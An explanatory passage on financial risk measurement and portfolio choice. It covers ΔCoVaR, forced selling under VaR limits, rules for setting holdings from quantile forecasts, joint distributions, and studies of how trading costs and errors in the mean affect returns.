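ΔCoVaR measures association, not causation. A common shock, such as a fall in house prices, can hurt both a bank and the system even if the bank did the system no harm. Another objection is that ΔCoVaR only reflects volatility. If the two returns are jointly normal, the quantile regression slope is the correlation times the ratio of the system's volatility to the bank's. Multiplying by the bank's distance from its median cancels the bank's volatility, so 5% ΔCoVaR is 1.645 times the correlation times the system's volatility. Quantile regression adds information only if the link between the bank and the system is stronger in the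 tail than elsewhere.

In Massacci's study of international stock markets, a measure of how closely the tails of different markets move together increased in periods of turmoil. Holding shares in several countries may therefore protect investors least against the largest losses.

### The objection that risk limits force selling

Suppose the fund with $10 million has a monthly VaR limit of $0.43 million. In a calm month it can hold the full $10 million. If the next month is volatile, the VaR per dollar held nearly triples, and the fund can hold only $3.45 million under the limit. It has to sell about $6.5 million of shares, probably while prices are falling.

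If many investors have similar limits, their sales push prices down further, which raises volatility and tightens the limits again. Suppose each rise in volatility causes selling that adds a further rise 0.4 times as large. An initial increase of 10% then grows to 10 + 4 + 1.6 + …, or about 17%. If the factor reaches 1, volatility keeps rising until new buyers arrive.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, showed this effect in a model of the whole market, where investors with VaR limits amplify volatility when prices fall. They also found that these investors often take more risk than others and lose more when losses occur, because the limit doesn't cap losses beyond the VaR. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, found that banks borrow less relative to their capital when their VaR is high, as the objection predicts.

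Switching from VaR to ES does not help with forced selling, because between the calm and the volatile month the fund's VaR rises by a factor of 2.9 and its ES by a factor of 2.8.

A floor under the volatility forecast works better. If the fund never assumes volatility below 5% a month, its VaR in calm months is 7.6% of the holding, and the same limit allows a holding of $5.7 million. When volatility jumps to 8%, the fund sells $2.2 million instead of $6.5 million. The drawback is that the fund holds less in calm months, when the market's return is highest relative to its risk. The stress period in the Basel ES calculation has a similar purpose, since capital that already allows for a crisis should rise less when one comes. A fund can also take several weeks to return within its limit, which spreads out the sales but leaves it with more risk in the meantime.

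Defenders of the limits add that investors without them also sell in a crisis, often later and under pressure from lenders. The outcome depends on how much of the market has similar limits and how quickly other investors start buying, both of which are hard to measure before a crisis.

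## Using quantile forecasts to decide how much to hold

How much an investor should hold depends on both the forecast of next month's return distribution and the investor's preferences among possible outcomes. Four common ways to choose a holding from a forecast are to maximise expected utility over the whole distribution, maximise expected return within a loss limit, scale the holding according to forecast risk, and maximise a chosen quantile of wealth.

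The table applies them to the market from earlier sections, where the expected excess return is 0.6% every month and the standard deviation is 3% in calm months and 8% in volatile ones. Each figure is the share of wealth in stocks, with the rest in Treasury bills. A share above 100% means borrowing.

| Rule | Calm month | Volatile month |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance utility, risk aversion 3 | 222% | 31% |
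| 5% Value-at-Risk of at most 4% of wealth | 92% | 32% |
| 5% expected shortfall of at most 5% of wealth | 89% | 31% |
| Volatility target of 15% a year | 144% | 54% |
| Highest 45% quantile of wealth, no borrowing | 100% | 0% |

The mean forecast is the same in both months, but the holding falls sharply under every rule when the tails widen. An investor who forecast only the mean and treated risk as constant would hold the same share in both months.

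### Expected utility over the whole distribution

Utility measures how much an investor values a given level of wealth. A common choice is power utility, $W^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where $W$ is wealth and $\gamma$ is risk aversion. The procedure is:

1. Join the quantile forecasts into one distribution and draw several thousand possible returns from it.
2. For each candidate share, compute final wealth and its utility in every draw.
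3. Choose the share with the highest average utility.

When returns are close to normal and the holding is modest, the optimal share is close to the mean-variance share $m/(\gamma\sigma^2)$. Skewness can make the two very different. Suppose the excess return is +1.6% with probability 0.9 and −8.4% with probability 0.1, or −0.4% with probability 0.9 and +9.6% with probability 0.1. Both distributions have a mean of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 3%, so the mean-variance share is 222% for both when $\gamma = 3$. If bills pay nothing, an investor with power utility and the same $\gamma$ would hold 169% in the first case and 381% in the second.

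An investor with 100% in stocks and no borrowing would value the second distribution above the first by only 0.03% a month, or about 0.3% a year. This fits the many earlier studies that Jondeau and Rockinger review, which found that mean-variance choices approximate expected utility well unless returns are very far from normal or the investor borrows heavily.

The rule also depends on extreme losses, the part of the distribution that forecasters know least about. At a share of 222%, a market fall of 45% takes all of the investor's wealth, and power utility with $\gamma$ above 1 assigns that outcome a utility of minus infinity. A single extreme draw can therefore rule out a holding that might look safe without it.

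### Expected return within a loss limit

With one risky asset and a positive mean, an investor under a loss limit holds as much as the limit allows. If the 5% Value-at-Risk may not exceed 4% of wealth, the share $w$ must satisfy

$$w\,(1.645\,\sigma - m) \le 4\%.$$

In a calm month this gives 4/4.335, or 92%, and in a volatile one 4/12.56, or 32%. The mean has little effect on these shares. Doubling it to 1.2% raises them to 107% and 33%, whereas the mean-variance shares would double. Under this limit, errors in the mean therefore do little harm, but the investor also barely responds to real changes in it.

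A limit on expected shortfall is better suited to a portfolio of many assets, because the calculation can use the method that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. Draw $N$ joint scenarios for the assets' returns and let $L_i$ be the portfolio's loss in scenario $i$. Expected shortfall, which this literature calls conditional Value-at-Risk or CVaR, is the lowest value of

$$\zeta + \frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(L_i - \zeta,\,0)$$

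over all loss levels $\zeta$, and the Value-at-Risk is a $\zeta$ that attains it. For the ten equally likely returns used in earlier sections and $\tau = 0.2$, the formula gives 11 at $\zeta = 0$ and 11 at $\zeta = 10$. It gives 9 anywhere from 3 to 6, and 9 is the average of the two worst losses.

The formula has the same kind of kink as pinball loss, so adding one variable per scenario makes it linear. A computer can then choose $\zeta$ and the portfolio weights together. *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions* (2025) does this for ten assets with 1,024 scenarios, and also caps how much the portfolio may trade at each date.

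Quantile regression can also produce the portfolio weights directly. With two assets, the return on asset 1 is regressed on the difference $r_1 - r_2$ at $\tau = 0.05$. If the slope is $b$, then $r_1 - b(r_1 - r_2)$ is the return on a portfolio with $1-b$ in asset 1 and $b$ in asset 2. Minimising pinball loss therefore picks the weights with the smallest gap between the portfolio's average return and its average in the worst 5% of cases. *Asset Allocation Strategies Based on Penalized Quantile Regression* (Bonaccolto, Caporin and Paterlini, 2015) extends this method with a penalty on the coefficients, which helps when there are many assets.

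### Scaling by forecast risk

The simplest rule divides a target volatility by the forecast one. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), a study of gold futures, sets

$$w = \min\left(2,\ \frac{\text{target volatility}}{\text{forecast volatility}}\right)$$

with a target of 15% a year, which is 4.33% a month. The cap of 2 stops the rule from borrowing without limit when markets are very quiet. To use quantile forecasts, replace the forecast volatility with the gap between the 95% and 5% quantiles divided by 3.29, its value for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The holdings differ from those of a volatility model only when the shape of the distribution changes.

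Every scaling rule relies on an assumption about how the mean return changes with risk. For a mean-variance investor, the right holding is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ if the mean is constant and to $1/\sigma$ if the mean rises in proportion to volatility. If the mean rises in proportion to variance, the right holding doesn't change with risk.

Whether adjusting the share held in stocks for volatility improves the Sharpe ratio depends on the assumption about the mean return. If the mean is always 0.6%, a constant share has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the Value-at-Risk limit and 0.52 for the mean-variance rule. If the mean is instead $3\sigma^2$, as in the earlier example where investors demand a reward for risk, it is 0.27% in calm months and 1.92% in volatile ones. The limit still cuts the share from 86% to 36% in volatile months, when the expected return is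 highest, and its Sharpe ratio is 0.58, against 0.62 for a constant share. There is little historical evidence for such a strong reward, which is why cutting risk in volatile months has looked attractive.

### Ranking choices by a quantile of wealth

An investor can also choose the portfolio with the highest $\tau$-quantile of wealth instead of maximizing expected utility. A low $\tau$ describes a cautious investor. Manski proposed such preferences in 1988, and Chambers, Rostek, and de Castro and Galvao later derived axioms for them. In de Castro, Galvao and colleagues' *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models* (2022), $\tau$ alone describes the investor's attitude to risk, whereas expected utility requires a whole utility function.

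The rule is close to Roy's 1952 "safety-first" principle, under which an investor tries to keep wealth above a floor. The chance of ending at or below the floor is at most $\tau$ exactly when the $\tau$-quantile of wealth is at or above the floor.

With one risky asset, a safe one and a single period, the $\tau$-quantile of a portfolio's excess return is the share in stocks, $w$, times the $\tau$-quantile of the excess return on stocks. The best share is therefore 100% if that quantile is positive and zero if it is negative, which means the investor buys stocks when the chance of their doing worse than bills is below $\tau$. That chance is 42% in calm months and 47% in volatile ones, so an investor with $\tau = 0.45$ holds only stocks in calm months and only bills in volatile ones. An investor with $\tau = 0.05$ never holds stocks, and one with $\tau = 0.5$ always does.

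With two risky assets, de Castro and colleagues derive conditions under which investors who maximize a quantile of their return diversify fully if that quantile is below the median and not at all if it is above. For example, suppose two stocks have independent, normally distributed returns, each with a mean of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 8%. Splitting the money equally between them reduces the standard deviation to 5.7%, which raises the 30% quantile from −3.6% to −2.4% but lowers the 70% quantile from 4.8% to 3.6%.

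These preferences can reverse when the same risk is added to both options, which cannot happen under expected utility. An investor who maximises the median prefers a 60% chance of +3% and a 40% chance of −5% to a certain 1%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of a crash that costs 10%, whichever option the investor picks. The median of the safe option is still 1%, but the median of the gamble falls from 3% to −5%, so the investor switches to the safe option.

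A plan that maximises a quantile of final wealth today generally stops doing so later, so the investor will want to abandon it (*Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, 2020). De Castro and Galvao (2019), in *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences*, avoid this by ranking each period's choices by the quantile of the current payoff plus the value of what follows. People may well think in terms of quantiles. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (2025) cites experiments in which people who could clearly compare the payoff distributions chose portfolios closer to a quantile maximiser's than to a mean-variance investor's.

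### Why several assets need a joint distribution

A portfolio's mean return is the weighted average of its assets' mean returns, but quantiles don't combine this way. Take two stocks with normal returns, each with a mean of zero and a 5% quantile of −10%. The 5% quantile of an equal mix is −7.1% if the stocks are independent, −9.7% if their correlation is 0.9, and zero if their correlation is −1. Separate forecasts for each stock, however accurate, are therefore not enough to calculate the portfolio's quantile, which also depends on how the stocks move together.

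Correlations also change. In the data that Jondeau and Rockinger used, the correlation between weekly German and French stock returns was 0.54 from 1973 to 1999 and 0.93 from 2000 to 2009. An investor who relied on the older figure would have greatly overestimated how much holding both reduced risk.

One answer is to apply each asset's own quantile forecasts to a shared history, a simple form of what statisticians call a copula:

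1. For each past month, record the quantile level at which each asset's return landed in that month's forecast distribution.
2. Keep the levels from the same month together.
3. Read off the returns at those levels from today's quantile forecasts.

Suppose that in one past month stock A's return was at its 3% level and stock B's was at its 10% level. If today's forecasts at those levels are −15% and −9%, the scenario is a 15% fall in A together with a 9% fall in B. Repeating this for every past month gives a set of joint scenarios for any of the rules above. The method assumes that assets move together now as they did in those months.

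Pedersen instead models the joint distribution, with a quantile regression for several returns at once. This method can forecast, for example, the chance that stocks and bonds both land in their lower tails. Pedersen found that the two markets depend on each other enough that combining separate forecasts gives a worse forecast of the joint distribution, including on new data.

Newer studies train neural networks to generate the scenarios. In *Factor-Based Conditional Diffusion Model for Contextual Portfolio Optimization* (2025), a network draws joint stock returns given each company's characteristics, and an optimiser chooses portfolio weights by trading off mean return against expected shortfall. These weights changed far more than those from simpler estimates, so the study added trading fees to the objective.

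Someone who needs to know only the risk of a fixed portfolio can avoid the problem by treating the portfolio's past returns as a single series. The sorted portfolios described earlier also avoid it by holding hundreds of stocks in equal amounts.

### What the portfolio tests found

More accurate forecasts don't reliably produce better portfolios. Across a large set of models, Cenesizoglu and Timmermann found a positive but weak relation between statistical accuracy and economic value. Differences in accuracy explained only a small part of why some models earned more than others. *Lost in Translation* (2024) calls the relation "often very fragile".

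Part of the reason is that the two measures weight errors differently. If a mean-variance investor's forecast of the mean is wrong by $\delta$, the resulting holding costs

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}$$

in certainty equivalent. With $\gamma = 3$, an error of 0.3 points costs 0.17% in a calm month and 0.02% in a volatile one, because the investor holds seven times as much in the calm month. Squared error counts the two mistakes equally.

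Ma and Pohlman (2008), in *Return forecasts and optimal portfolio construction*, made an early case for using quantiles. They found that factors' effects on stock returns vary substantially across quantiles, and proposed two ways to use this information to build portfolios. Under what they call mild conditions, their methods forecast more accurately than mean regression and can add more value, though this doesn't show what an investor would have earned.

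Jondeau and Rockinger (2012) ran a more demanding test in *On the Importance of Time Variability in Higher Moments for Asset Allocation*, dividing wealth each week among US, Japanese, British, German and French stocks and a safe asset. Their model combines GARCH volatilities, changing correlations and skewed, fat-tailed shocks whose distribution changes shape with recent shocks. They estimated it on data from 1973 to 1999 and tested it on data from 2000 to 2009.

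They compared an investor who kept constant weights with one who forecast only volatilities and correlations, and with one who also forecast skewness and tail thickness. The last investor maximised a four-term approximation to power utility. For $\gamma = 5$ it is, up to a constant,

$$m_1 - 2.5\,m_2 + 5\,m_3 - 8.75\,m_4,$$

where $m_k$ is the average of the portfolio return raised to the power $k$. The table gives the results for that level of risk aversion. The fee is what the constant-weight investor would pay each year to switch.

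| Strategy | Return, % a year | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Fee, % a year | Average loss in worst 1% of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 3.4 | 16.5% | 0.03 | – | 8.9% |
| Volatility timing | 4.4 | 17.0% | 0.09 | 3.0 | 7.9% |
| Timing with the whole distribution | 4.3 | 15.6% | 0.09 | 4.4 | 6.8% |

Forecasting the shape therefore added 1.4 points a year. The gain fell to 0.6 points at a risk aversion of 10 and to about 0.3 at 15, since more cautious investors hold less stock.

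Several details weaken the result. The two timing strategies have almost the same Sharpe ratio. From 2000 to 2004 both had negative fees, −0.8 and −0.2 points, so constant weights did better. The fees for the full decade are higher than those for either half, although they should fall between the two. A rough calculation that subtracts 2.5 times the variance from the return, using the table's figures, gives gains of only 0.5 points for volatility timing and 1.6 for the full distribution. The 1.1-point gap between them is close to the reported 1.4, but it comes almost entirely from lower volatility.

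The gain also depends on letting both skewness and tail thickness vary. When Jondeau and Rockinger held either one constant, the fee dropped to 2.3 or 2.4 points, below that of plain volatility timing. A real effect could disappear when the model is simplified slightly, but the gain could also be luck. They left out trading costs on the grounds that index futures are cheap to trade.

In the more recent *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek (2025) report results after trading costs. They train neural networks to choose weights on 11 stock portfolios, including the market, standard style factors and industries, to improve a chosen quantile of current payoff plus future value. They fit the first model on five years of daily data, test it on the next two, then add those two years to the training data and repeat.

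| Portfolio | Return, % a year | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 7.96 | 9.21% | 0.87 | 21.4% |
| Scaled by market volatility | 8.81 | 13.32% | 0.66 | 35.3% |
| Targets 10% quantile | 7.10 | 7.59% | 0.94 | 21.3% |
| Targets median | 8.63 | 10.11% | 0.85 | 27.0% |
| Targets 90% quantile | 9.46 | 11.92% | 0.79 | 33.3% |

Only the portfolio that targeted the 10% quantile had a higher Sharpe ratio than the unmanaged one, and its largest fall was only 0.1 points smaller. The comparison with volatility scaling makes the new method look better than it should, because the scaled portfolio was more volatile than the unmanaged one. A harder benchmark, which scales each factor by its own volatility, reproduced some but not all of the 10% portfolio's defensive behaviour.

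A simpler exercise gives the study's best evidence that tail shape matters beyond volatility. Each month the researchers divided every factor's 10% quantile by its volatility, bought the factors with the mildest tails and sold those with the worst. This strategy earned 1.04 points more in the following month when tails differed widely between factors than when they were similar. It lost money when tails were similar, so the signal works only in some markets.

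### Trading costs

Trading costs matter little for an investor who moves between the market index and bills. In the two-state example, cutting the stock holding from 92% to 32% of wealth costs 0.06% of wealth at 10 basis points (0.10%) per dollar traded. If each month has a 90% chance of being in the same state as the month before, the investor trades about 1.2 times a year, counting both purchases and sales, and pays 0.07% of wealth a year. The mean-variance investor, whose stock holding moves between 222% and 31% of wealth, pays 0.23%.

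In practice, forecasts and prices both change every month. *Dynamic Scenario-Based Portfolio Optimization for Multi-Asset ETFs* (2026) found that small changes in target weights could come with much more trading, because the manager also has to undo the drift that price moves cause. Trading costs estimated only from changes in the targets are therefore too low.

Trading costs can cancel the benefit of forecasting the tails. *Revisiting Equity-Bond Diversification under Tail Risk and Structural Market Change* (2026) compared six optimised portfolios of exchange-traded funds with an equal-weighted one. Before costs, all six had smaller maximum drawdowns. As costs rose to 20 basis points per dollar traded, some lost that advantage. The problem is worse with more frequent trading. *Multi-Horizon Echo State Network Prediction of Intraday Stock Returns* (2025) tested forecast-based portfolios rebalanced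 every ten minutes, and after costs an equal-weighted buy-and-hold portfolio could beat them.

Overconfident forecasts raise trading costs, since a distribution that is too narrow leads to a holding that is too large. In *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, Wright (2026) corrects forecast distributions for equity index futures, giving most weight to the errors that change the holding most. The correction reduced the loss from decisions, net of costs, by over 30%, and cut the share of periods in which a trading or position limit was binding from 16.0% to 5.1%. But the Sharpe ratio improved only from −3.62 to −2.29, so the strategy still lost heavily.

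### Errors in the mean

The strongest case against elaborate tail forecasts is that a small error in the mean can hurt an investor more than the forecasts help. In the two-state market, a mean-variance investor with $\gamma = 3$ who knows the true mean and which kind of month is coming gains 2.6% a year in certainty equivalent over one who holds the best constant share. With 20 years of data, the standard error of the estimated mean is 0.39 percentage points a month. By the formula above, this error reduces the timing investor's certainty equivalent by 1.9% a year on average and the constant-share investor's by 0.8%, which lowers the advantage of timing to 1.5%. By comparison, in the example at the start of this section, knowing the skewness was worth about 0.3% a year to an investor without borrowing.

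The positions in Jondeau and Rockinger's test were also sensitive to the estimated mean. The volatility-timing investor held on average 89% of wealth in French stocks and −30% in German ones, largely because the model's estimate of the mean return was about 1.3 points a year higher for French stocks. A mean estimated from 27 years of returns has a standard error of around 3 points a year. US stocks returned 14.3% a year over the estimation period and 1.2% over the test period, and no forecast of the tails could offset that change.

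An investor with a good mean forecast would gain a lot from it. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) forecasts the market's mean return from the share of news that ChatGPT-3.5 identified as good, and reports certainty-equivalent gains of 1.51% to 4.73% from 2006 to 2022 after costs of 50 basis points. But ChatGPT-3.5 was trained on text from most of that period, so part of the gain may come from hindsight.

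Investors who use return forecasts should account for uncertainty about the mean. In *Sequential learning, predictability, and optimal portfolio returns*, Johannes, Korteweg and Polson found significant gains on new data for investors who allowed for both estimation error and changing volatility, and they attribute earlier failures largely to leaving these out. An investor can average each draw's utility over many plausible values of the mean, which reduces the holding when the mean is uncertain. A simpler option is to use the long-run average return as the mean forecast for the market, use the tail forecasts to set the total amount in stocks, and cap each asset's weight so that no single estimate of a mean can dominate the portfolio.
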